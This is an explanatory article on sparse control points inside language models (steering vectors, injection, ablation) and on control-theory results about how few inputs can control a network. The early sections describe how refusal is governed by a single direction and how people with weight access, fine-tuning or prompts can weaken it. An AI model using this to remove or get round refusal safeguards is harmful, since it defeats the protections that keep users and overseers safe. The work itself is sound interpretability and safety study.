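# Sparse control points inside language models as steering tools and attack surfaces

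## What a control point is and who can reach it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by passing long lists of numbers through a stack of layers. Some of its behaviours, such as refusing a dangerous request or answering in a formal tone, seem to depend on relatively few places in that stack. A control point is a place inside the model where a small change reliably alters a behaviour. It can be a neuron, an attention head, a direction among the internal numbers or a small region of the model's weights.

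Control points appeal to people who want models to behave well, because adjusting one site costs much less than retraining a model. But if a few sites control a behaviour, anyone who can reach them can control it too, including people who want to remove it. Whether control points help alignment or help attackers depends partly on what happens when someone adjusts one, and partly on who has the access to do so.

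### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that ranges in length from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then reads from that vector and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no computing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far, and an addition stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A small change at a middle layer therefore reaches every layer above, which helps explain how a single site can matter so much.

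Elhage and colleagues studied toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward neurons, so the mechanisms they found might not carry over to larger models. The additive structure, however, is part of the architecture and carries over. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) start from the same equations to study six chat models with four to eight billion parameters.

Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens. For the current token, a head gives each earlier token a weight, mixes information from their residual streams in those proportions, and adds the result to the current token's stream. In "the letter from the three banks was late", a head might carry the fact that "letter" is singular to "banks", where the model has to predict "was" rather than "were".

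The second part, the feed-forward layer, is a set of neurons that handle one token at a time. A neuron cannot compare tokens, as Chu and colleagues stress, so it can work only with what attention has already brought into the stream. It computes a single number from the stream, its activation a, and then adds

a w

to the stream, where w is a vector that training has fixed. Only a changes from token to token. A neuron can push harder or more gently, but always along the same line. A feed-forward layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so these lines cannot all be independent of one another, and a push along one of them will usually be a partial push along others.

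An activation direction is a more abstract site: any line through the space of possible residual stream vectors. It need not match the line of any one neuron, and dozens of neurons and heads may each write a little along it. Directions matter more than single coordinates because a coordinate, such as the 500th number in the vector, has no meaning of its own. Rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

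### Injection and ablation

Researchers do two basic things to a control point. Injection adds a signal. If h is the residual stream vector for one token and v is the chosen direction, then

h becomes h + a v

where the number a sets the strength and its sign sets which way the push goes. This has the same form as a neuron's ordinary contribution. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, accordingly treats forcing a neuron's activation to some value and adding a multiple of its vector from outside as one operation. The equivalence fails in models that rescale the feed-forward output before adding it to the stream, as Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 do.

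Ablation takes a signal away. For a direction v of length 1,

h becomes h − (h · v) v

where h · v, the dot product, measures how much of h lies along v.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. If h = (5, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, so h has 3 units along v and, by Pythagoras, 4 units at right angles to it. Injecting with a = 2 gives (6.2, 1.6), which has 5 units along v. Ablating gives (3.2, −2.4), which has 0 units along v. Both operations leave the 4 units at right angles unchanged.

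A second token with h = (0, 5) has 4 units along v. Injection adds the same amount to every token, so the second token rises to 6 units and stays one unit ahead of the first. Ablation sets both to zero, so later layers can't use this direction to determine which token had more of whatever v represents.

Ablation also refers to a narrower operation, setting one neuron's activation to zero. This removes only that neuron's contribution, so other neurons and attention heads can still contribute to the same direction. Projecting out a direction removes the combined contribution of all of them, but later layers can add it back.

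The effect of an injection depends on its dose, which is the size of the injection divided by the size of the activation it is added to. In the example, the dose is 2/5, or 0.4. The strength a means little by itself because, as Liu explains, each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before processing it, so only the vector's direction gets through. If v is at right angles to h, which Liu found to be roughly the usual case for single neurons, an injection of size 2 turns a vector of length 5 by about 22 degrees and a vector of length 500 by about a quarter of a degree.

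### Steering vectors

Anyone with the weights can read a neuron's vector straight off them. A trait such as formality has no labelled column to read, so researchers estimate its direction from examples. They write the same messages twice, once formally and once casually, run both versions through the model, and record the residual stream at some layer. Then they subtract one average from the other:

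v = (average activation on formal text) − (average activation on casual text)

Suppose two formal messages produce activations (4, 2) and (6, 2), and their casual versions produce (1, 2) and (3, 4). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 3), so their difference is v = (3, −1). Averaging the differences between pairs, (3, 0) and (3, −2), gives the same answer, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains. The two differences have the same first coordinate but not the same second, so v matches neither exactly. It summarizes the differences well when formal and casual activations form two well-separated clusters, but less well when individual pairs differ in many directions.

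The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of messages share, such as their subject matter, but it leaves accidental differences in place. If the formal versions are all longer, the vector will partly encode length as well as formality.

Activation steering means adding such a vector to the model's activations while it runs. The weights don't change, and the model returns to normal as soon as the additions stop. This difference of means is still a widely used way to compute the vector, according to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), but it yields a different candidate for every layer and token position, and researchers have to choose among them.

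A direction can also come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many directions, called features, of which only a few are active at once. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) reports using such features to steer formality in nine languages, including Amharic and Georgian, which were not used to find the features. About 90% of the steered completions stayed in the right language. Most of the rest switched to English, and this happened more often when steering towards informality. The informal direction apparently also pushed the model somewhat towards English. This is a small, harmless side effect, meaning a change that steering causes in a behaviour it was not meant to alter.

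Subramani, Suresh and Peters coined the term "steering vector" in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022). They froze a small GPT-2 model and, for each of many target sentences, used gradient descent to search for a vector that would make the model produce that sentence when added to its hidden states. The search worked almost perfectly in the middle layers but mostly failed at the very beginning and end of the network. They also averaged the vectors for positive and negative restaurant reviews separately, and used the difference between the two averages to flip the sentiment of new sentences.

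Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed steering vectors without the search. For each vector, they ran a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through the model and subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%.

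A single pair gives a noisy estimate, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over hundreds. Each pair was one multiple-choice question with two opposite answers. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, adding the hallucination vector raised the average probability of the made-up answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. Subtracting the vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, lowered the sycophancy score from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the score slightly, to 0.60.

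Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that in each of 13 open chat models, one direction governed whether the model declined a request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, find that refusal still depends on one direction despite the extra features.

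### Who can reach the inside of a model

All of these experiments required access to the running model's internals, and people have that access in very different degrees.

The developer has full access. It holds the weights and runs the software, so it can record or change any activation. It can also retrain the model if a control point turns out to be a liability.

Anyone who downloads a model with open weights can manipulate its internals almost as fully as the developer can. They may lack the developer's training data and computing power, but injection and ablation need little of either. For this reason, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) groups developer access and open-weight access together as the settings in which direct manipulation of activations is a real risk. Downloaders have one advantage, which is that the developer cannot recall weights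 it has already released.

A customer who can fine-tune a closed model supplies training examples, and the provider runs the training that changes the weights. The customer may never see an activation or know where any control point lies, yet the training can still move or weaken one. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) notes, citing work from 2023, that fine-tuning for an ordinary task can inadvertently override guardrails from earlier training.

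A component supplier's access to control points depends on what it supplies. The supplier of a base model that others build on, or of an adapter (a small set of extra weights that plugs into an existing model), can shape a control point before the company that deploys the model receives the weights. The supplier of the serving software, which runs the model, has access closer to the developer's, since every activation passes through its code.

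Ordinary users can only type prompts, but prompts also change activations. Heyman and Vandeputte measure this change by taking a response that the model wrote under an instruction, running the same response without the instruction, and taking the difference in activations. On this view, a prompt is activation steering that the model performs on itself. When they prompted a three-billion-parameter Llama model to be sycophantic, the shift was strong on some tokens and barely present on others, whereas the usual steering methods add the same vector at the same strength to every token.

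Mishra and colleagues prove that, in one strict sense, no prompt can reproduce what someone with direct access can do by adding a steering vector to a model's activations. There are only finitely many prompts of a given maximum length, and each produces one set of activations, so the activations that prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points gives, with probability one, activations that no prompt produces. The proof covers difference-of-means vectors as well as random ones. Even a vector chosen to force a match at one token leads to a mismatch at the next.

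Experiments on three small models fit the theorem. A search procedure that exactly recovers a prompt from its natural activations failed at the first token when given steered activations. The natural activations closest to the steered ones usually came from the same prompt without steering.

The theorem offers weaker protection than it may seem to. It covers only exact equality between internal states, and a model may well behave the same way in a state that is merely close. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to future work. A user also doesn't need the same internal state to get the same behaviour, and they acknowledge that some prompts might get past a model's safeguards with activations that look nothing like the steered ones. The proof does rule out the common inference that a user can switch a behaviour off because someone with the weights can, so the claim about users needs its own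 evidence.

### State, input and actuator

In control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, the state of a system is the set of numbers that describe it at a given moment. An input is a signal from outside that changes the state, and an actuator is a point where an input acts directly. In a heated house, the state is the temperature of every room, the input is the heat, and the actuators are the radiators. Heat can also reach rooms without radiators through open doors.

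In a transformer, the state is the collection of residual stream vectors, one per token, and it changes from layer to layer, so layers act as time steps. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) treats the direction of each vector as the state, since rescaling discards most of the information in its length. It models attention as a force that depends on other tokens and the feed-forward layer as a push on each token separately. An injected signal a v is then an input, and the site where it enters is an actuator. Ablation is also an input, computed from the current state to cancel part of it, which engineers would call feedback.

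A person's access to a model determines where they can put actuators. A developer, or anyone with open weights, can put one at any layer and along any direction. Fine-tuning is a different kind of intervention because it changes the model's weights instead of adding an input to a fixed model. A user can put actuators only at the input tokens and must rely on the model's own layers to carry the effect further. This need not limit the user severely, because control theorists have proved that a few well-placed inputs can sometimes steer an entire network.

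## How few inputs can control a network

Most of control theory's exact results concern linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the inputs. If x(t) lists the values of a network's n nodes at time step t, and u(t) lists the inputs at that step, then

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

The matrix A holds the weights of the links between nodes, and B records which nodes the inputs act on and how strongly. A transformer is not linear, so theorems about this equation don't automatically apply to it. But theorists can count exactly how many inputs a linear network needs, and according to *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), a linear approximation can determine whether a nonlinear system is controllable near an equilibrium.

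Consider a network of three nodes. Node 1, the hub, feeds nodes 2 and 3, the leaves, through links of weight 1, and the only input acts on the hub. Suppose first that no node has any memory, so that each value depends only on what has just arrived:

x1(t+1) = u(t)

x2(t+1) = x1(t)

x3(t+1) = x1(t)

Both leaves receive the same signal at the same time, so after the first step they always have the same value. No sequence of inputs can leave one of them at 1 and the other at 0.

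Now give the leaves some memory. Leaf 2 retains 0.5 of its value from one step to the next, and leaf 3 retains 0.4:

x2(t+1) = x1(t) + 0.5 x2(t)

x3(t+1) = x1(t) + 0.4 x3(t)

If every node starts at 0 and the hub receives the inputs 10, −4 and 0, then after two steps both leaves are at 10 and the hub is at −4. In the third step, leaf 2 keeps 5 and leaf 3 keeps 4. Both receive −4 from the hub, so they end at 1 and 0. The single input can now separate the leaves, but it had to be ten times as large as the difference it produced.

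### The rank condition

Rudolf Kalman published a general test for this in 1963. Applying the equation three times, starting from zero, gives

x(3) = A²B u(0) + AB u(1) + B u(2)

Here B is where an input lands, AB is where its effect has moved one step later, and A²B is where it has moved after two. Whoever controls the system can choose the three inputs freely, and so can reach every weighted sum of these columns and nothing else. For n nodes, the columns form the controllability matrix

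C = [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

and further steps add no new directions. The system is controllable, meaning that some input can move it from any state to any other, exactly when C has rank n, which means that n of its columns are independent.

Without memory, the columns for the three-node network are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The rank is 2, and the reachable states form the plane where the two leaves have equal values. With memory, the third column becomes (0, 0.5, 0.4). This is not a multiple of (0, 1, 1), so the rank is 3 and one input controls all three nodes.

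It helps to work the same example with letters. If the links to the leaves have weights p and q, and the leaves retain shares r and s of their values, then the determinant of C, which is zero exactly when the rank falls short, is

p q (s − r)

Memory therefore helps separate leaves only when they retain different amounts. Two leaves that both retain 0.5 are as hard to separate as two that retain nothing.

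### Counting inputs from the wiring alone

Kalman's test requires the value of every weight. For a gene network or the internet, researchers may know which nodes are linked but little about how strong the links are. In 1974 C.-T. Lin proposed a test that needs only the wiring. He called a network structurally controllable if some choice of nonzero weights makes it controllable, in which case almost every choice does. This is because the determinant is a polynomial in the weights, and a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a thin set. In the example above, that set is where r equals s, and a small random change to the weights moves the network off it. A missing link has a weight fixed at zero, which no such change can alter. In the network without memory, r and s are both fixed at zero, so the determinant is zero for any p and q.

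Lin proved that only two features of a network's links can prevent structural controllability. One is a node that no input can reach by following links. The other is a dilation, a group of nodes with fewer nodes feeding it than it has members. Two leaves without memory form a dilation because only the hub feeds them. A leaf with memory has a link to itself, so it counts as one of the nodes feeding the group. One such link is enough to remove the dilation, as *Control Principles of Complex Networks* shows for the same star-shaped network.

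Lin's theorem can check a proposed set of inputs, but it gives no quick way to find the smallest set, and a search through every combination of n nodes means 2ⁿ − 1 tests. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, replaced the search with maximum matching, a standard problem in graph theory. A matching is a set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. A node counts as matched if one of these links points at it. They proved that if the largest possible matching in a network of N nodes has M links, then full control takes

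N − M

independent inputs, or one input if the difference is zero. The unmatched nodes are the driver nodes, the nodes that need inputs of their own.

This is because the links of a matching form separate chains and loops. Each chain can carry one independent signal from its first node to its last, so it needs only one driver, however long it is. In the star without memory, both links start at the hub, so a matching can include only one. The network therefore needs 3 − 1 = 2 drivers, the hub and either leaf. If the leaves have links to themselves, a matching can reach both, so the hub is the only driver, which agrees with the rank condition.

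Computers find maximum matchings quickly, so Liu and colleagues could count the drivers in 37 real networks, the largest with more than 300,000 nodes. They then shuffled each network's links in two ways and counted again. The first shuffle kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing links, and the second kept only the total number of links.

| Network | Nodes | Drivers | Drivers after the first shuffle | Drivers after the second shuffle |
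|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast gene regulation | 4,441 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 8.3% |
| Web pages at nd.edu | 325,729 | 67.7% | 62.2% | 1.2% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% | 28.7% | 39.6% |
| Roundworm neurons | 297 | 16.5% | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| Trust between Slashdot users | 82,168 | 4.5% | 27.8% | under 0.01% |
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The four gene networks examined needed inputs at 75% to 97% of their nodes. This was a surprise, because such networks regulate cells and one might expect evolution to have made them easy to control. Some of the smallest shares came from social networks. In the manufacturing company, input to one person out of 77 would in principle have been enough to control the network.

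Liu and colleagues concluded that the number of drivers depends mainly on how many links each node has, and much less on where the links lead. Sparse networks with a few heavily connected hubs need the most drivers, while networks with many links spread evenly need few. In a large random network averaging k links per node, counting both directions, the share of drivers is roughly e^(−k/2) when k is large, or about 0.7% for k = 10 and 0.005% for k = 20.

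The Slashdot row fits this conclusion badly, because shuffling its links raised the share of drivers sixfold without changing any node's link counts. Ghasemi, Pósfai and D'Souza (2019), in *Diversity of structural controllability of complex networks with given degree sequence*, looked for the most and the fewest drivers that a network with given link counts could need. The gap between the two varied dramatically with the link counts, so link counts alone can determine the number of drivers in some cases but leave a wide range possible in others.

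The drivers also tended not to be hubs. When Liu and colleagues sorted the nodes of random networks into thirds by number of links, drivers were much more common in the least connected third than in the most connected one. In the real networks, the average driver had fewer links than the average node, or about as many. Matching helps explain this. A node becomes a driver when no link is available to match it, and a node with many incoming links usually has one available. The hub of the three-node network is a driver only because it has no incoming links.

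This pattern depends on how one defines the network's state. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) defines it as quantities on the links, with each node turning incoming signals into outgoing ones. Under those dynamics, the drivers are more likely to be nodes with many outgoing links. A map of the links alone is therefore not enough to tell whether hubs are good places to intervene.

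### When nodes have dynamics of their own

In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) accept the mathematics of Liu and colleagues but reject the assumption behind their counts. Liu and colleagues used the continuous-time version of the linear equation, in which a node without a link to itself holds its value until something changes it. In the step-by-step version, such a node loses its value at once. These behaviors are physically opposite, but both put a zero on the diagonal of A, and the rank comes out the same. The zeros give every node identical dynamics, and one input cannot control identical leaves independently.

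Cowan and colleagues argue that real nodes are rarely like that. A neuron without input returns to its baseline at a rate that depends on the cell, molecules in a gene network break down at different rates, and species in a food web reproduce and die on different schedules. Each process acts as a link from a node to itself. If every node has one, these links alone form a matching that covers the whole network, so N − M is zero and one input suffices for any network. They add that, unlike many natural systems, a network with only zeros on its diagonal cannot settle down by itself in continuous time. Its eigenvalues, the numbers that determine whether disturbances grow or die away, add up to zero, so they cannot all be negative.

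The three-node network supports their objection. It needs two inputs, but only one when the leaves retain different shares of their values, even though the wiring between nodes is unchanged. On this view, the roundworm figure of 16.5%, or 49 neurons, describes a model in which no neuron has a decay rate of its own. Cowan and colleagues concede that ignoring the nodes' own dynamics may be reasonable over times too short for them to matter. But structural controllability treats every weight as either zero or free, so it cannot represent dynamics that are present but too slow to matter.

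A count of one means one independent signal, which may have to act on many nodes. For example, one signal can control three unlinked nodes that retain different shares of their values over time, but it has to be sent to all three. Cowan and colleagues show that, in general, the signal has to act on a set of nodes from which links lead to all the others.

An input that can bring a network to a given state may not be able to keep it there. In the example, one input can bring the leaves to the values 1 and 0 but cannot hold them there. If the hub stays at a constant value h, leaf 2 settles at 2h and leaf 3 at about 1.67h, so leaf 2 always ends up 20% higher. Holding both leaves at chosen values takes two inputs. Cowan and colleagues consider the single-input result neither reasonable nor practical for real networks, and therefore distrust structural controllability as a guide. They think it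 is more useful to ask whether a network is almost uncontrollable, meaning that controlling it requires excessively large inputs.

*Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026), a survey of control with few inputs, distinguishes Lin's notion from a stricter one, strong structural controllability, which requires a network to be controllable for every choice of nonzero link weights. A colouring rule tests whether a set of driven nodes achieves this. The driven nodes start black and the others white. Whenever a black node has exactly one white node among those it feeds, that node turns black too. The set works if every node ends up black.

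In the star, the black hub feeds two white leaves, so the process stops immediately, and the network needs a second driven node to guarantee control for all weights, including those that make the leaves identical. One input is enough for almost all weights. Ballotta and colleagues note that the difference could matter if an adversary can alter the weights, because the adversary could choose a rare combination for which the smaller number of inputs fails.

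### The fewest nodes to touch

For someone looking for control points, the number of sites matters more than the number of independent signals. In *Minimal Controllability Problems*, Olshevsky (2013) assumes A is fully known and looks for the smallest set of nodes on which inputs must act to make the system controllable.

His starting point is a test based on eigenvectors. A left eigenvector of A is a list of weights v for which the weighted sum v · x evolves without regard to anything else in the network. If a single input acts on the nodes with strengths b, then

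v · x(t+1) = λ (v · x(t)) + (v · b) u(t)

where λ is the eigenvalue that goes with v. If v · b is zero, the input never affects this sum, and the system cannot be controllable. The converse also holds, so the system is controllable exactly when v · b is nonzero for every left eigenvector. In the three-node network with memory, there are three such sums:

| Weighted sum | Multiplied at each step by | Nodes involved |
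|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | {1} |
| 2 x1 + x2 | 0.5 | {1, 2} |
| 5 x1 + 2 x3 | 0.4 | {1, 3} |

The nodes involved in a sum are the eigenvector's support. An input that acts on none of them cannot affect the sum. If the eigenvalues are all different and the input acts on at least one node in every support, almost any choice of strengths will control the network. Finding the fewest nodes is then a hitting-set problem, which asks for the smallest set that shares at least one member with each set on a list. Here the hub alone is enough, because node 1 belongs to all three supports. The two leaves together are not enough, because one support is {1}, which contains neither leaf. In the version without memory, driving the hub fails because one of the sums is x2 − x3, which doesn't involve the hub.

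Hitting-set problems are NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve all of them in a time that grows only as a power of their size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Olshevsky showed that the problems that arise from the supports of eigenvectors are also NP-hard, because any list of sets can be turned into a matrix whose eigenvectors have supports that encode the list. One of his examples uses the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. No single number belongs to all four, but each set contains 1 or 2, so the smallest hitting set has two numbers. The corresponding network has eight nodes and needs inputs at three of them, two for the hitting set and one that the construction always adds.

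Olshevsky proved that it is NP-hard even to approximate the smallest number of nodes needed to control a network within a factor of c log n, for some constant c. This remains true for symmetric networks, where each link has the same weight in both directions.

Greedy selection does about as well as this limit allows. It starts with no inputs and repeatedly adds the node that most raises the rank of the controllability matrix, never removing an earlier choice, until the rank is n. In the three-node network with memory, either leaf would give rank 1 and the hub gives rank 3, so the method picks the hub and stops.

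Its guarantee comes from a short argument. Suppose the best possible set has k nodes. Together they reach every eigenvector that the inputs chosen so far have missed, so at least one of them must reach 1/k of those. The greedy choice reaches at least as many. The number still missing therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − 1/k at each step and falls below one after about k log n steps. If five nodes could control a network of 1,000, greedy selection would need at most about 35. (When eigenvalues repeat, the argument needs more algebra, but the bound has the same form.)

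Greedy selection did far better in practice. Olshevsky generated 10,000 random networks with up to 100 nodes, and a single node was enough in 9,990 of them, while the other ten needed two. He had no theoretical explanation for results this good. He had also discarded networks with two nearly equal eigenvalues, which removed some of the difficult cases. A network can also pass the controllability test while being close to failing it. The controllability matrix was so sensitive to rounding errors that the standard software routine for computing its rank often gave nonsensical answers for networks of as few as 20 nodes, so Olshevsky had to count eigenvectors instead.

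Highly symmetric networks can need far more inputs. Ballotta and colleagues describe undirected networks containing pairs of twins (nodes with the same neighbours), in which values spread along the links and even out. The difference between two twins' values evolves independently of the rest of the network, so a controller must act on at least one twin in every pair. In the extreme case, this requires inputs at nearly half the nodes, even though all the eigenvalues are different. The random networks in Olshevsky's experiment would not be expected to have this kind of symmetry.

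Engineers often have to choose from a fixed list of actuators, each of which may act on several nodes at once. *Minimal Actuator Selection* (Ballotta and Joseph, 2026) shows that choosing the fewest needed to control the network is an integer linear program, even if the choice must allow for a few failures. Good solvers exist for this type of problem, so finding an exact answer no longer requires trying every combination, though the worst cases remain hard.

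### Steering to one target

Full control, the ability to put a language model into any state, is more than most people want. Someone who wants the model to refuse more or less often needs something closer to reachability, the ability to move a system from a given state to one particular target.

Reaching a single target state can take far fewer inputs than full control. In the star without memory, full control takes two inputs, but an input at the hub alone can bring the network from zero to (0, 1, 1). *Minimal Reachability is Hard To Approximate* (Jadbabaie, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme example, in which every other node feeds node 1. One input at node 1 is enough to bring that node from 0 to 1 and leave the rest at 0, while the number of inputs needed for full control grows in proportion to the network's size.

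Finding the fewest inputs for one target is nonetheless the harder problem. A solution to the controllability problem also works for any single target, but it is a poor approximation because it may use hundreds of inputs where one would do. In *Minimal Reachability Problems*, Tzoumas, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2015) proved that finding the smallest set is NP-hard and proposed efficient algorithms with guaranteed limits on how far their answers could be from the best one. Two years later, the same three researchers and Olshevsky showed that a guarantee of this kind rested on a false lemma from the optimization literature.

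The lemma concerned diminishing returns, the property that an addition is never worth more later than it is now. Greedy selection works well when this property holds, because it can safely pass over an option that currently looks useless. The natural measure of progress towards a single target is the squared distance between the target and the nearest reachable state, but Jadbabaie and colleagues found a small example in which this measure lacks diminishing returns. The target is (−1, 1, 1), and the available directions are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). With only the first direction, the squared distance is 3, and adding the third leaves it at 3. With the first two directions, the squared distance is 1, and adding the third reduces it to 0. A method that looks only one step ahead therefore cannot judge the third direction's value.

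No cleverer method can fully repair this. Acting on every node always works, and it uses at most n times as many inputs as necessary. Jadbabaie and colleagues proved that for any δ between 0 and 1, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor below roughly

2^((log n)^(1−δ))

This grows faster than any power of log n, so it is far worse than the c log n limit for full controllability. The proof relies on an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, and the result holds even if the algorithm is allowed to miss the target by a certain margin.

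Their hard cases resemble the star without memory, where a signal travels one step and then disappears. Each input then contributes essentially one column of a fixed matrix, and the task is to build the target from as few columns as possible. Statisticians call this variable selection, the problem of explaining data with the fewest variables, and earlier work had shown that it is hard to approximate. Controllability is easier to approximate because its goal splits into separate eigenvectors and an algorithm can count how many it has reached, whereas a single target has no comparable parts to count.

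Jadbabaie and colleagues explicitly leave open whether an efficient algorithm could come within a factor of √n, so Ballotta and colleagues overstate the result when they say that even the slightest improvement on acting everywhere is intractable. The theorem is also about worst cases. An experimenter might still find one good site in a particular network by trial and error, but no efficient method can always tell whether a much smaller set would have worked. Like the other counts, this result puts no limit on how large the inputs may be.

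## What control through few inputs costs

A network can satisfy the rank condition and still be impossible to control in practice, because real actuators have limits. A motor can deliver only so much force, and a language model's output breaks down if an injection is too large.

The three-node network from earlier has one input at the hub, and leaves 2 and 3 retain 0.5 and 0.4 of their values at each step. Starting from zero, the inputs 20, −9 and 0 reach a target of 0 at the hub, 1 at leaf 2 and −1 at leaf 3 in three steps. After two steps, both leaves are at 20 and the hub is at −9. In the third step, leaf 2 keeps 10, leaf 3 keeps 8, and both receive −9 from the hub.

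Control energy is the sum of the squared inputs, which here is 400 + 81 = 481. The target with 1 at both leaves is just as far from zero, but it takes only the inputs 0, 1 and 0, an energy of 1. The difficulty lies entirely in pushing the leaves apart. If they retain shares r and s, the energy for doing so is

(4 + (r + s)²) / (r − s)²

| Leaf 2 retains | Leaf 3 retains | Inputs | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
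| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.5, −1.25, 0 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 20, −9, 0 | 481 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 200, −99, 0 | 49,801 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none will do | infinite |

The first three rows all pass the rank condition, but a network made controllable only by a tiny change still takes a great deal of input energy to control.

If the leaves retain 0.5 and 0.4, removing the limit on how early the controller can start lowers the energy from 481 to about 203. Adding a second actuator on leaf 2 lowers it far more. The hub can then send −1 to both leaves while the new actuator adds 2 to leaf 2, for an energy of 5. The lowest energy possible with any combination of inputs is about 4.

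### The controllability Gramian

Engineers summarise the cost of every target at once in the controllability Gramian, which is the controllability matrix multiplied by its own transpose:

W = C Cᵀ

The least energy that takes the network from zero to a state x is then

xᵀ W⁻¹ x

For the three-node network with shares 0.5 and 0.4, the rows of W are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1.25, 1.2) and (0, 1.2, 1.16). The last two are nearly the same because the hub affects both leaves in almost the same way.

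Moving one unit along an eigenvector of W takes energy equal to 1 divided by its eigenvalue. The worst case, the hardest target at distance 1 from zero, therefore takes 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue. Here that eigenvalue is about 0.0042, so the worst case is about 240.6. The target (0, 1, −1) has a squared length of 2, so its energy of 481 is 240.5 per unit of squared length, almost exactly the worst case. When the leaves retain 0.9 and 0.1, the worst case is about 4. If the smallest eigenvalue is zero, some states can't be reached with any amount of energy, and the network is uncontrollable.

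### How the cost grows with the network

Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, used this worst case to ask what happens as networks get larger. They begin with a one-way chain in which every link has weight 1/2 and the only input acts on the first node. One driver is enough for such a chain, but the signal halves at every link, so the last of n nodes needs an input of 2ⁿ⁻¹ to reach 1, and the energy is

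4ⁿ⁻¹

That is about 262,000 for ten nodes and 275 billion for twenty.

Their general result covers symmetric networks that are stable, meaning that disturbances die away. If ρ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of A, and inputs act on k of the n nodes, then the worst-case energy is at least

(1 − ρ²) / ρ^(2(n/k − 1))

with n/k rounded up. Each step can open up at most k new directions, so some directions only become reachable through inputs given about n/k steps before the end. By then those inputs have shrunk by a factor of ρ or more at every step. Giving the controller more time cannot get around the bound.

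With ρ = 0.9 and one input, a network of 100 nodes has a worst-case energy of at least 200 million. With ten inputs, the bound falls to about 1.3, but it returns to 200 million if the network grows to 1,000 nodes. So for a fixed number of inputs, the energy grows exponentially with the size of the network, as long as ρ stays below some fixed value less than 1. To keep the energy below a fixed limit, the number of inputs has to grow in proportion to the network.

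Raising the energy limit reduces the number of inputs needed by surprisingly little. Pasqualetti and colleagues analyse a large ring in which every node repeatedly averages its value with those of its two neighbours. By their formula, keeping the worst-case energy to 100 requires inputs at no fewer than 16% of the nodes. Allowing an energy of a million, ten thousand times as much, still requires inputs at no fewer than 7%.

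A low bound doesn't guarantee low energy, but they also show that controlling a fixed fraction of the nodes can be enough. They divide a ring into equal segments and put inputs at both ends of each one, which cancel whatever arrives from neighbouring segments. Each segment then behaves like a small separate network, and the energy stays constant however many segments the ring has. Placing the same number of inputs at random did not keep it constant. Bof, Baggio and Zampieri (2015), in *On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks*, still considered it an open question whether a fixed fraction is enough in general.

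Bof and colleagues also showed that the energy needed for control can grow exponentially even in networks that are not symmetric. Their bound covers stable networks with positive weights in which every node can reach every other, and it depends on how unevenly centrality, a measure of a node's importance, is spread among the nodes. Networks whose nodes are all about equally central are hard to control. Simulations suggest that unequal centrality alone does not make a network easy to control. When they placed inputs at a third of the nodes in two kinds of random network, choosing the least central nodes worked best. They could not explain why, though the result resembles the finding that driver nodes tend to avoid hubs.

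Some large networks nevertheless take little energy to control from one node. If every link in the one-way chain has weight 1 instead of 1/2, the signal arrives undiminished, and the hardest target requires a control energy of 1 however long the chain is. Links in a symmetric chain also send signals backward, so a long chain with weights above 1/2 is unstable. The signal must therefore weaken along any long symmetric chain that is stable.

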